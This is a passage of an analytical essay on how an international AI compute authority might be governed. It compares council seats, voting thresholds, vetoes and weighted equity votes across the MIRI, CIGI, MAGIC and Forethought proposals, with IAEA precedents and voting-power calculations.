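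Two months later, Scher and colleagues replaced this arrangement with an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The council may invite other parties to its debates. Scher and colleagues expect that it may grow to include states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. All other states would still be welcome as parties to the agreement.

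The paper's main reason is that decision-making should reflect who holds power over AI. The United States and China lead the field, and no agreement could work without them. By the paper's estimate, a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. If only those two countries had to stop, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The paper's other reason is that an agreement can respond faster to new developments when fewer states must approve changes to it. This is a serious consideration for compute limits, which would need regular tightening.

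The six-month estimate supports giving both countries a seat, but the estimate of a couple of years weakens the case for giving seats only to them. If a bilateral halt would fail within a couple of years without the rest of the world, other states' cooperation is also essential, and they could ask for seats in exchange. Scher and colleagues answer that nearly all states would join anyway. They expect some to recognize the danger and others to want security or access to AI infrastructure, and they say sanctions could persuade the rest. MIRI's first draft has a similar incentive, since *If Anyone Builds It* would deny non-parties any AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

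The IAEA's history gives this answer some support. Its membership grew from 103 in 1973 to about 180 in 2025 while the Board grew by one seat, so a small chance of a Board seat did not keep states from joining. But the IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology, and most of them had no reactors or weapons programme to give up. A compute authority would require more of a country such as France or South Korea, which has its own AI companies. A government that had to stop those companies from training larger models would care who could lift the restriction, which under MIRI's second draft would be the United States and China.

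ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, includes an International AI Safety Commission, but the executive summary does not name it or list its organs or members. The summary therefore cannot be used to compare the Commission's council with the others. It refers readers to the full plan for details of the international institutions.

CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues, suggests a political council and a separate scientific commission. This division could make it easier to choose council members, because governments could fill the council on political grounds and still get competent advice from the commission. States with little expertise would find it easier to claim a seat than if the council had to supply the expertise itself. A framework convention could also leave the exact list of seats to a later protocol. Miotti's compute-cap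 treaty postpones the creation of the whole agency, including its council.

### Whether the US–China council resembles the IAEA Board

MIRI says that its two-member council emulates the IAEA Board, and the grounds for membership are similar. The IAEA Statute gives seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the council's members, the United States and China, are the two most advanced in AI. In both cases the drafters thought that the states best able to build the technology had to take part in governing it.

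The IAEA has never filled its Board by capability alone. Elected members held ten of the 23 seats on the first Board and hold 22 of the 35 today. Even the American draft of 1955, the least generous to elected members, gave them six of sixteen seats. Some of the designated seats also go to states that lead only their own region. If the MIRI council followed the same rule, it would need the leading AI state from Africa, Latin America and every other region, plus a larger number of elected members. A council of the United States and China matches only the first step of the IAEA's procedure, which designates the most advanced states, and reduces their number from ten to two.

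The comparison works better for the IAEA's founding. The United States and the Soviet Union began with quiet talks, while the Americans drafted a statute with seven other states. The twelve-state group came next, followed by the conference of 86. A first agreement between Washington and Beijing could develop in the same way. But the United States and the Soviet Union brought in other states before the agency existed, when every state could still refuse to join. MIRI's council would already have its powers when it considered new members, so its two founders would have less reason to share those powers.

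Inviting other parties to debate would not make up for this. Ghana and Tunisia had that status at the IAEA in 1962, and it was tolerable because an amendment giving their region more voting seats was already awaiting ratification. No such amendment is pending for the MIRI draft. China's case in 1984 is a more encouraging precedent for a state with a strong AI industry, since the two founders might soon find such a state more useful on the council than off it. That precedent does not help a state whose only claim to a seat is that the rules apply to it.

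### Which states have a claim to a seat

These disputes would be hard to settle by choosing a single measure to allocate the seats. An IAEA working group examined six measures in 1988 and concluded that none could produce an ideal Board on its own. All six have counterparts for compute, and each would favour different states.

| Measure examined at the IAEA | Counterpart for compute | States that would gain most |
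|---|---|---|
| Member states in each area | The same | African states |
| Population | The same | India and China |
| Nuclear power development | AI chips installed | United States and China |
| Nuclear research capability | AI research capability | United States and China |
| Production of source materials | Production of chips and chipmaking machines | Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and Taiwan if it could take part |
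| Financial contribution | The same | United States, China and Japan |

A group of experts tried again in the 1990s with a combination of criteria. It found fair support for the list but could not agree on how to weight them. This is unsurprising, since a government can work out beforehand which weights would give it a seat.

The leading AI states have the strongest practical claim to seats, because a limit on training does nothing if they ignore it. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which announces a proposal for a treaty overseen by national AI safety institutes, likewise treats American and Chinese membership as a condition of success. The usual objection is that the leaders would run the body in their own interest and keep their seats after losing their lead. Ranking states every year, as the IAEA does, would partly address this. In practice, the same large states have kept their IAEA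 seats for decades, though China did gain one through the ranking.

The ranking would need a measure, and the best candidate is installed chips. Spain proposed something similar for the IAEA in the 1980s, with designated seats for the states that had the most nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the agency. Ranking states by chips would meet Egypt's old demand for proof, since inspectors would be counting chips anyway, and it would give governments a reason to declare chips they might otherwise hide. But it would also reward them for buying more chips, which a restrictive treaty is meant to discourage. Fixing the ranking at the date of signature would remove that incentive but would also freeze the list.

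*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, the proposal for the IOCCR, suggests that France, the United Kingdom and the European Union, or any other willing parties, could set up the authority without waiting for the two largest powers, the United States and China. The founders could write the rules on seats before those two powers joined. However, a council without either country would have authority over only a small part of the world's compute, and both could demand new rules as a condition of joining. The early members could best protect themselves by offering both countries designated seats from the start.

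**Chip-making states.** Belgium's 1956 argument applies with little change to the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose governments could make the counting of new chips work or fail. Reserving a seat for such states could give a permanent privilege to whoever controls a bottleneck today. The IAEA dealt with the same problem by making its uranium producers take turns, and it abolished their seats after sixteen years. A compute treaty could similarly reserve a seat for the main suppliers that expires or comes up for review after ten years. Neither MIRI draft reserves one. Under the first, the Netherlands would have to compete with the rest of its region for an elected seat, and under the second it would need an invitation.

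**Nuclear powers.** ISIA's five designated members are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. In 1969 Pakistan proposed permanent seats on the IAEA Board for the nuclear-weapon states, arguing that nobody else could claim such a privilege, but found little support. For AI, the argument would be that nobody can easily force a nuclear power to close a data centre, so it is worth offering it a seat to gain its consent. Using the NPT's list also avoids a dispute over how to rank countries. However, Russian companies are well behind the leaders in AI, India has nuclear weapons and a large technology industry but no designated seat, and tying rank to nuclear weapons makes those weapons more attractive. The best reply is that the five can already block action in the Security Council, so an authority that might one day ask the Security Council for sanctions would need their cooperation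 whether or not they sat on its own council.

Most states have no frontier AI company but would still have to accept inspections and limits on chips. India's 1956 warning would apply again, because a handful of rich countries would decide what everyone else may build. Including these states also has a practical purpose, since anyone with enough money and electricity can put chips in a new country, and an authority therefore needs willing governments everywhere, even where there are no large data centres yet. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, a campaigner's essay, applies the argument for inclusion to the founding of a treaty and criticises a tightly US-led coalition that would exclude China and dozens of other states. MIRI's second draft includes China, which answers the objection about rivalry but not the one about excluding other states.

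Those who want a small council reply that a large one is slow. In 1987 the United States argued that a Board of 44 would make consensus harder, meetings difficult to schedule and costs higher, and might turn an executive body into a legislature. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden answered that more members would make the Board more transparent and satisfy the regions that felt excluded. Neither side could cite experience, since the Board had never been that large. The American concern matters more for AI, because a dangerous training run might last only weeks. But the council need not make every urgent decision itself. MIRI's first draft lets ISIA's director-general tighten some limits for thirty days without the council, which makes a larger, slower council more workable.

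Middle-sized states may have more bargaining power than their AI industries suggest. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a summary of a panel discussion, mentions pooled resources, market leverage and new forms of regulation as ways for countries such as Singapore and Malaysia to shape AI safety. A group of these states could agree to join only if the treaty included written regional quotas. They would do best to insist on this before the treaty came into force, since the IAEA's members found it much harder afterwards.

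### Whether companies should have a seat

One reason to give private companies seats is that they own many of the chips and employ most of the people who know what can be done with them. A council of diplomats could unknowingly set a limit that was easy to evade or that stopped harmless work. There is also a precedent for private members in the International Labour Organization, a UN agency that sets labour standards, where employers and trade unions together hold half the votes on the governing body.

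That precedent does not transfer well. Governments can decline to ratify a labour standard, whereas a compute council would order inspections of particular data centres and might refuse a licence for a particular model. A company with a vote would be judging itself or its competitors. Under either MIRI draft, the council would mainly restrict what such companies do, so a company excluded from cases involving itself or its competitors would have little to vote on. Companies would still have influence without a seat, because the American government would hear from its AI companies before every important vote, and the Chinese government would presumably hear from its own.

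Companies could advise the council without voting. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests this role for them in a voluntary network of the national bodies that test AI models. Countries with established institutes would be core members and make the decisions, and countries new to the field would be associates. Companies, universities, international organisations and other countries would be observers and give expert advice in working groups on specific projects. A compute authority could give companies the same role, but it could hardly deny some member states a say in its decisions. Unlike associates in a voluntary network, parties to a compute treaty would have to obey those decisions.

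## Majority, consensus and veto

A council's voting rule determines which members can pass a decision and which can block one. Where each member has one vote, this depends on how many votes a motion needs, how the rules treat members who abstain or are absent, and whether any member has a veto. The IAEA decides by majority. MIRI's first draft would also allow majority decisions, after a day's search for consensus, while its second draft would require the United States and China to agree.

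### How the IAEA votes

Under the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), each of the 35 Board members has one vote, and a majority of those present and voting decides most questions. Setting the amount of the budget requires a two-thirds majority. The Board can decide by simple majority to require two-thirds for other subjects. A quorum is two-thirds of all Board members, or 24.

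The General Conference follows much the same pattern. Each member state has one vote, more than half of the members make a quorum, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions. Financial questions, amendments to the Statute and the suspension of a member require a two-thirds majority.

In practice the Board prefers consensus and votes only when that fails. The twelve states that prepared the Statute in 1956 worked this way. Some announced that they would raise reservations at the conference that followed, but none blocked the text, according to Mayhew. A government finds it harder to disown a decision if it had the chance to object and did not. When the Board voted on Iran in September 2026, Iran's mission complained that members had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually", although the Statute does not require consensus.

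The Board has voted on Iran several times since 2025. In June 2025 it found that Iran was not complying with its non-proliferation obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. In June 2026 it told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September 2026 it reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. For the June 2026 vote, an Iranian newspaper article, Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, and a Russian report, Mail.ru's *ТАСС*, give the same count.

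| Resolution on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed | Votes for, as a share of all 35 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 54% |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 60% |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 66% |

Russia and China voted against all three resolutions. One African state joined them each time, Burkina Faso in 2025 and Niger in 2026.

Abstentions do not count as votes, so every two lower the number of votes needed by one. In September 2026, 34 members took part. If all of them had voted yes or no, the resolution would have needed 18 votes, but with eight abstentions it needed only 14, or 40 per cent of the Board. A state that dislikes a resolution but abstains to avoid the dispute therefore makes it easier to pass than if it had voted no.

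The resolutions might have failed under a rule that counted abstentions differently. All three had the 18 votes needed for a majority of the whole Board, though the first had only one to spare, and all three had two-thirds of the votes cast. But none had two-thirds of all members, which is 24 votes, and the September resolution was one vote short. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires two-thirds of all members for matters of substance in the executive council of its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If a treaty requires "two-thirds" without specifying whether that means votes cast or all members, a council could end up arguing about whether a motion had passed.

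These votes had little effect on Iran. By September 2026, three months after the resolution, it had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or accounted for its enriched uranium. The Straits Times also considered the Security Council unlikely to act, because Russia and China, which had lost by twenty votes in Vienna, have vetoes there. A compute authority that decided by majority but relied on the Security Council for sanctions would be subject to the same vetoes.

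### The rules in the two MIRI drafts

*Article III* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the part of MIRI's first draft that sets up ISIA's organs, gives each of the 15 council members one vote. On matters of substance, the members first seek consensus with the director-general's help. If they don't reach it within 24 hours, they vote, and a change passes with a majority of those present and voting. A tie rejects the change. Appointing or recalling the director-general requires a two-thirds vote. The quorum is also two-thirds, or ten members.

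The 24-hour wait resembles a rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the OPCW's plenary defers a contested vote for a day while its chairman looks for consensus. But the Convention then requires two-thirds of the votes cast, whereas ISIA would require only more than half. A group that has eight votes has little reason to make concessions during the 24 hours, except to make the decision look more legitimate. A day is also short for a delegation that has to get new instructions from a capital in another time zone.

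If all 15 members vote, eight votes carry a motion, so the ten elected members can outvote the five designated ones. Ten is also exactly two-thirds of the council, which is enough to appoint a director-general whom all five designated members oppose, or to hold a valid meeting without them. If only the ten elected members attended, six votes would carry a motion, or four if four members abstained. To block an appointment or deny the council a quorum, the five designated members would need at least one elected member to join them.

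The IAEA's designated members have more protection than ISIA's. The 22 elected members can outvote the 13 designated ones on an ordinary motion, but they are two short of the 24 needed to pass a budget or form a quorum. The designated members can therefore block a budget or prevent a meeting if they act together. MIRI's draft uses much the same fractions as the IAEA Statute, but ISIA's designated members hold exactly a third of the seats, and blocking a two-thirds vote takes more than a third when everyone votes. They could block one if a single elected seat became a designated one. The draft doesn't explain the difference, which may well be accidental.

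Article III also does not specify whether appointing a director-general requires two-thirds of all members or two-thirds of those voting. In the second case, seven members could make the appointment at a meeting of ten. In the Conference of the Parties, ISIA's plenary, each party has one vote and a quorum is more than half the parties, but the article sets no threshold for decisions. The parties would need to agree on one before the Conference first meets, because it would adopt the budget, elect ten council members and revise the annexes.

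The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues replaces majority voting with agreement between the United States and China. All "proactive" decisions need consensus, and either country can also veto decisions by the CTB, the secretariat. The draft does not define "proactive", but the word presumably covers decisions the council itself must initiate, such as budgets, appointments and invitations to new members.

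A member can block a measure that needs the council's approval simply by not agreeing to it, but must object openly to block a CTB decision that stands unless vetoed. For example, the CTB could authorise a training run above the usual limit for medical technology, and the authorisation would stand unless Washington or Beijing vetoed it. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement lets the CTB decide quickly while each country gives up as little autonomy as possible.

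Their precedents include the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each verified the other's compliance. No third country could outvote either side. But those treaties mainly limited the numbers of missiles and warheads, and these limits could stay unchanged for years. Limits on compute would need regular revision, and each revision would give either government a chance to refuse.

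Either country could weaken the authority without using a veto. The two members would pay for the regular budget and would have to agree on its size, and at least every four years they would have to agree on a director-general. The article has no fallback if they fail to agree, so either government could leave the CTB without money or a head by withholding consent. At the IAEA, by contrast, two-thirds of the Board can approve a budget over the objections of the rest.

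The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* has no voting rule for ControlAI's International AI Safety Commission, but it includes the aim of preventing international controls from collapsing when states become rivals. A voting rule could undermine that aim if a powerful state left after losing an important vote, or if rivals used vetoes to stop the Commission from doing anything.

### Coleman's power to act

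In 1971 the American sociologist James Coleman proposed comparing voting rules by the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a motion. He called this share the power of a collectivity to act. In a council of three, there are eight possible combinations. A motion passes in four of them under a simple majority rule, a share of 0.5, and in only one under unanimity, a share of 0.125.

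With *n* members there are 2ⁿ splits, so a council of 15 has 32,768. Under a simple majority, every split that passes a motion has a mirror image that defeats it, and the result is exactly 0.5. For a threshold of ten, one adds up the number of ways in which ten, eleven, twelve or more members can vote yes:

3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1 = 4,944

Dividing by 32,768 gives 0.15.

On substantive matters, the Security Council needs nine of 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members. If those five all vote yes, the other ten members can vote in 1,024 ways, of which 848 include at least four votes in favour. A proposal therefore passes in 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes, a proportion of 0.026.

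| Rule | Splits that pass a motion | All splits | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIA, ordinary decision (8 of 15) | 16,384 | 32,768 | 0.50 |
| ISIA, appointing or recalling the director-general (10 of 15) | 4,944 | 32,768 | 0.15 |
| Security Council (9 of 15, with all five permanent members) | 848 | 32,768 | 0.026 |
| Unanimity of two, as in MIRI's second draft | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Unanimity of five | 1 | 32 | 0.03 |

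By this measure, the council of the United States and China could act more easily than a council of 15 with a two-thirds rule, because it has only two members to satisfy. But each new member with a veto would halve the figure, from 0.25 to 0.125 with three members and about 0.06 with four. With five, the council would find it almost as hard to act as the Security Council does. This supports Scher and colleagues' preference for a small council, and it gives the two founders a further reason not to admit anyone else, unless new members received a vote without a veto.

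The measure treats all splits as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin, but states do not vote that way. If 26 Board members had tossed coins over the September 2026 resolution on Iran, the chance of 23 or more yes votes would have been about 1 in 23,000. The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored that resolution together, while Russia and China opposed it together. States also negotiate before a vote and often drop proposals that would lose. The IAEA's two-thirds rule for its budget scores only 0.02 if all 35 Board members vote, lower than the Security Council's rule, yet the Board regularly approves budgets.

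The figure for a council of two depends especially on this assumption. Suppose the United States and China each support half of all proposals. If they decide independently, both vote yes a quarter of the time, which gives the 0.25 in the table. If they always agree, half the proposals pass, and if they always disagree, none do. The two governments might agree readily on reporting accidents but hardly ever on chip exports. The measure is therefore useful for comparing rules before anyone knows what the members will disagree about, but not for predicting how often a particular council will reach a decision. It also leaves out abstentions, which matter in the Security Council because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

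### Outvoting the states that own the chips

Majority rule prevents a single government from blocking every decision that it or an ally dislikes. But it can produce decisions that the most important members will not carry out. Suppose eight members of ISIA's council voted to cut the training limit to a third of its current level, and the United States and China voted against. Both governments would have to order their companies to stop training runs that had been legal the day before. ISIA could not give those orders itself, and the other members would have little hope of forcing the two largest AI powers to comply.

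A majority could also affect what these states pay. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes that each party contribute to ISIA's budget on a scale derived from the UN's, within a floor and a ceiling that the Executive Council sets. The United States and China would contribute the most, and eight other Council members could vote to raise the ceiling. If either country left in protest, ISIA would lose that country's money and cooperation.

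Supporters of majority voting can reply that states accept this risk when they ratify a treaty. Russia and China remain members of the IAEA after losing the votes on Iran, but those resolutions placed demands on Iran, not on them. A closer precedent is the IAEA Board's resolution of September 2022, which called on Russia to end its actions at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Only Russia and China voted against it, but Russian forces stayed at the plant. This suggests that a large majority adds little pressure when a state has strong reasons to refuse. It does not prove that a great power would ignore every vote against it, because Russia was at war and had more at stake than a state that had to cancel a training run.

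A formal veto would make it easier for powerful states to obstruct decisions, although its supporters sometimes argue that it merely recognises power those states already have. A government that defies a majority publicly breaks the treaty and may lose trust or face sanctions, whereas casting a veto is legal. Governments would therefore probably use a veto more often than they would openly defy the council. The strongest case for a veto is that the United States and China might refuse to join without one, which would leave a more active council with almost nothing to control.

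A majority might also prefer weaker limits. Many poorer states want more computing power, and some of them would hold elected seats. Eight members of ISIA's council could raise the training limit as easily as they could lower it, even if the United States and China both considered the increase dangerous. But on the council of two, the two governments could relax the limits together if they came under pressure from their companies and wanted larger models, and no other party would have a vote.

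Neither draft has different voting rules for tightening and loosening a limit, though such rules could reduce both problems. For example, a council of 15 could tighten a limit with eight votes, including that of the United States or China. This rule scores 0.43 on Coleman's measure, not far below the score for an ordinary majority. Neither country could block a tighter limit alone, but the other members could not impose one that both opposed. Loosening a limit could require ten votes, including those of both countries. That rule scores 0.07. Either country, or any six members, could keep a limit in place.

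This arrangement would still let a majority bind one of the two powers against its will, and that power might refuse to sign. Giving both countries a full veto while keeping the threshold at eight votes would score 0.18, better than the two-thirds rule. Extending the veto to all five designated members would reduce the score to 0.03, so the number of vetoes matters a great deal if states won't join without one.

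### What stays in force when nobody decides

Under both drafts, the existing rule stays in force if a vote to change it fails. ISIA's council needs a majority to make a change, and the council in the November 2025 draft needs consensus. Depending on the subject, keeping the existing rule may leave a limit in place or allow something dangerous to continue.

Under the November draft, failure to agree on an individual training run mostly leaves a limit in place. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so it does not go ahead if the two governments stop cooperating. This is a good use of the veto, because each country can protect itself against a run that the other is willing to permit. Developers may also use only training techniques on an approved list for these runs, so a new technique remains forbidden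 until the CTB adds it.

A fixed limit on compute, by contrast, loosens as algorithms improve, even if the council never votes to raise it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the council left the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for three years, developers could train models within it that would originally have needed 27 times as much compute. That is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

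| Matter before the US–China council or the CTB | If the two countries cannot agree | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run cannot start | Limit |
| A new training technique | Monitored runs may not use it | Limit |
| A permanent cut in the 10²⁴ FLOP limit | The old limit stays | Permission that grows as algorithms improve |
| Extending an emergency cut beyond thirty days | The cut lapses | Permission |
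| The CTB's budget | The CTB has no new budget | Permission in practice, if inspections stop |

A proposal to cut ISIA's training limit could also fail in its council, but eight members would be enough to pass it, and no single government could block it.

The length of a deadlock matters much more than the time a vote takes. If the compute needed falls threefold in a year, it falls by about 0.3 per cent in a day, so ISIA's 24-hour search for consensus barely loosens the limit. A month's delay loosens it by about 10 per cent, and six months' delay by about 70 per cent. A deadlock as long as the one over the IAEA Board's enlargement, now in its twenty-eighth year, would make the limit meaningless. A rule that lets one member block a decision year after year is therefore a stronger argument against a large council than slow procedures are.

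Sudden advances are an exception. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A council might have little warning of the next such advance. The director-general's emergency powers would help at first, but under the November draft both countries would have to approve the new limit within thirty days.

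If they worked, research restrictions would slow this process. Suppose they halved the rate of progress, so that the compute needed fell threefold every two years. It would then take about five and a half years, rather than about two years and nine months, before a model equivalent to GPT-4 could be trained within the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A divided council would have more time, but a frozen limit would still eventually fail.

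A treaty could instead make tightening the default. The annual review in Miotti's compute-cap proposal would put tightening on the agenda but not require it. A stronger version would automatically cut the limit to a third of its current level each year unless the council voted to keep it unchanged. If the council required consensus, either the United States or China could block that vote, so the veto would protect safety measures rather than obstruct them.

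But the cut could not continue for long. To keep verification as strong, the authority would also have to lower the limit on the size of clusters that owners may keep outside monitored facilities. If the limit started at 16 H100-equivalents and fell threefold each year, it would be about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and 0.6 after three. The rule would then apply to a single H100, and later to ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor. An automatic schedule might therefore work for about two years before governments had to decide on something else. Some governments might also refuse to sign a treaty whose limits tightened without their consent.

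The budget is easier to protect from deadlock. One clause could keep last year's budget in force until members agreed on a new one, and another could keep the director-general in office until they agreed on a successor. Inspections could then continue without either side getting what it wanted on the limits.

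## Weighted votes and the joint research unit

A compute authority with its own laboratory would have to decide who pays for the research, who directs it and who receives the results. An authority that only conducts inspections can largely avoid these questions.

A joint laboratory for advanced AI would be very expensive. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a proposal for such a laboratory, puts the annual budget of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, at $1.2 billion. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects that the largest AI training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends continue, which is more than 800 times CERN's annual budget. A government that paid half of that cost would be unlikely to accept the same vote as one that paid a thousandth.

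An inspectorate's work also follows fairly directly from its treaty, since inspectors have to visit each declared cluster. In a laboratory, someone has to decide whether to build, say, a medical system or a general-purpose one, and when the work has become too dangerous to continue. An inspection report has little value to anyone who was not worried about the site, whereas a member state could copy a trained model and use it for its own purposes, including military ones.

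A laboratory that also set the limits for everyone else would have a conflict of interest, because lowering those limits would protect its own monopoly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* separates the two roles, giving monitoring to an international agency and development to a US-led partnership of allies. Scher and colleagues give the CTB divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research, but none for training models. The American consultants of 1946 preferred a combined body, partly because they thought good scientists would not join an agency that only did policing.

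### MAGIC and GUARD

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's membership to be as wide as possible. Powerful states such as the United States and China might champion it with an initial coalition, but they would have to promise early that every other country could take part. Access to the laboratory would be much narrower, and only selected researchers would do the most advanced work.

The selectors would consider expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and "international representation as possible". The words "as possible" resemble Baruch's qualification in 1946 and could have a similar effect, since most people with the right experience work for American or Chinese companies. A country could therefore belong to MAGIC without any of its citizens working there. The researchers would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for leaking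 secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere.

MAGIC would share its benefits equitably among members. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific, perhaps an extension of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. This knowledge costs almost nothing to share, so every member could have all of it. Sharing becomes harder if MAGIC later builds safe general-purpose systems that can do a large part of the world's paid work, because members would then have to divide an income. The paper gives no formula for this, and "equitably" could mean equal shares, shares by population or shares by contribution.

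Hausenloy and colleagues want thorough vetting before MAGIC shares its research with outsiders, including researchers from signatory countries. If MAGIC found a way to get the same performance out of a much smaller model, for example, anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make them far more capable. Whoever did the vetting would decide what the governments that paid for the laboratory could know about its work. The paper does not assign this task to any organ, and it proposes no council, voting rule or scale of contributions.

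*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) made MAGIC more powerful shortly afterwards. MAGIC would set the compute limit for the rest of the world, certify the national regulators that supervise smaller but still risky projects, and run the only laboratory allowed above the limit. The conflict of interest is therefore greatest in this proposal. Work on powerful systems could go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe and beneficial, but the paper has no rule for cases where the experts are satisfied and the Chinese government is not, or the reverse.

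The emergency powers have the same gap. Miotti and Wasil want a "kill switch" that would let world leaders halt training or withdraw a model from use, and regular drills to test it. They describe how regulators would detect a danger and raise the alarm, but not how many leaders would have to agree to use the switch. Miotti's compute-cap treaty leaves this to later negotiation too.

The executive summary of ControlAI's plan leaves the details of how GUARD, the plan's joint research unit, would be constituted to the full text. But the plan's phases raise a problem for whoever governs GUARD, because some body would have to declare that the twenty years without superintelligence could end and the development of powerful AI could begin. The planners of 1946 faced the same problem with the stages of the American handover and never resolved it.

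### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought discusses seats, shares and thresholds in much more detail. Its note, which it calls work in progress, includes a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation provisionally called "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

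The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but it is left out because its absence might make it easier for China to join. Forethought presumes that the United States would reject China as a founder. Taiwan and China could both buy in later.

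Members would invest in the organisation and hold equity in return. Votes would be in proportion to equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| Later investors, in stages | 23% | Countries only; companies and individuals would receive profits but no vote |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half in equal shares and half by population | Influence over decisions is a benefit of membership only |

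A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The note does not settle how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 per cent. If they divided it equally, each would hold about 1.9 per cent and have a seat. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold roughly 0.2 per cent and have no seat, and the Netherlands would be close to the threshold.

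Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). In the main text, these decisions include releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), deploying the model, and choosing the principles the AI should follow.

The draft treaty in the appendix adds several major decisions to the list: choosing the company that would develop AGI under contract, transferring intellectual property, excluding a would-be member, and enforcing or amending the agreement. Two-thirds would also have to approve a policy on safe scaling, and the principles for the AI should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. But the draft treaty omits the requirement that six founders agree, a large difference that may be a slip or a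 simplification.

Countries outside the organisation would be in good standing if they had verifiably not tried to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without its permission and had not attacked a member. In return they would receive part of the profits, access to some of its models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outside countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Members would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries were in good standing, so an outside country could lose its share of the profits and its AI-related trade without having a say.

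The income would also be modest for most of them. If 190 countries qualified, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's population, would hold around 0.9 per cent of the equity, and Kenya around 0.06 per cent. India's share would be less than a fiftieth of the American one, though even a small share of a company that automated most of the world's work could be worth a great deal.

### What a share of the votes is worth

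A member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its influence. Suppose an organisation has four members, and A holds 52 per cent of the votes, B 20, C 15 and D 13. Under a simple majority rule, A decides every vote and the others have no influence, but under a two-thirds rule A needs the support of at least one other member.

| Members in favour | Votes | Result under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
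| A alone | 52% | Fails |
| A and D | 65% | Fails |
| A and C | 67% | Passes |
| A and B | 72% | Passes |
| B, C and D | 48% | Fails |

A can block any motion, since the other three together have only 48 per cent. A needs the support of B or C to pass one. D's vote never changes a result, because a motion backed by A and either B or C passes without D, and A and D together have only 65 per cent, which is not enough.

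In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf suggested measuring a member's power by counting how often its vote changes the result. Six combinations of yes votes pass a motion here. A's vote is needed in all six, B's in two, C's in two and D's in none, so their shares of the power are 60, 20, 20 and 0 per cent. B has paid a third more than C for the same influence, and D has paid 13 per cent of the costs but has no influence. On Coleman's measure, the organisation's power to act is 0.375, compared with 0.5 under a simple majority.

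A small change in the threshold can matter more than a large change in the shares. If the rule required 65 per cent instead of two-thirds, A could also pass a motion with D, and D would then have as much power as B. A small investor in a joint laboratory should therefore do this calculation before it signs, and again whenever someone buys or sells a share.

This happened to Luxembourg in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy each had four votes, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. Proposals from the Community's Commission needed twelve votes to pass. The other five members' votes in favour always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg could never change the outcome by turning eleven votes into twelve.

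### Counting the votes in Forethought's draft

Forethought's proposal has the same problem on a larger scale, because some of the equity has no vote. When the organisation starts, only the founders have invested, and they hold 67 of the 100 points. If the two-thirds rule applies to the votes members can cast, the United States has 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent, and could make major decisions by itself under the draft treaty in the appendix.

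Selling shares would not necessarily reduce that figure. The United States would fall below two-thirds only if other countries held more than 26 voting points, so they would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. The United States would keep its two-thirds if companies, which do not vote, bought most of those points. Even if the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carried votes, the other countries would start with 25 points, just short of what they needed.

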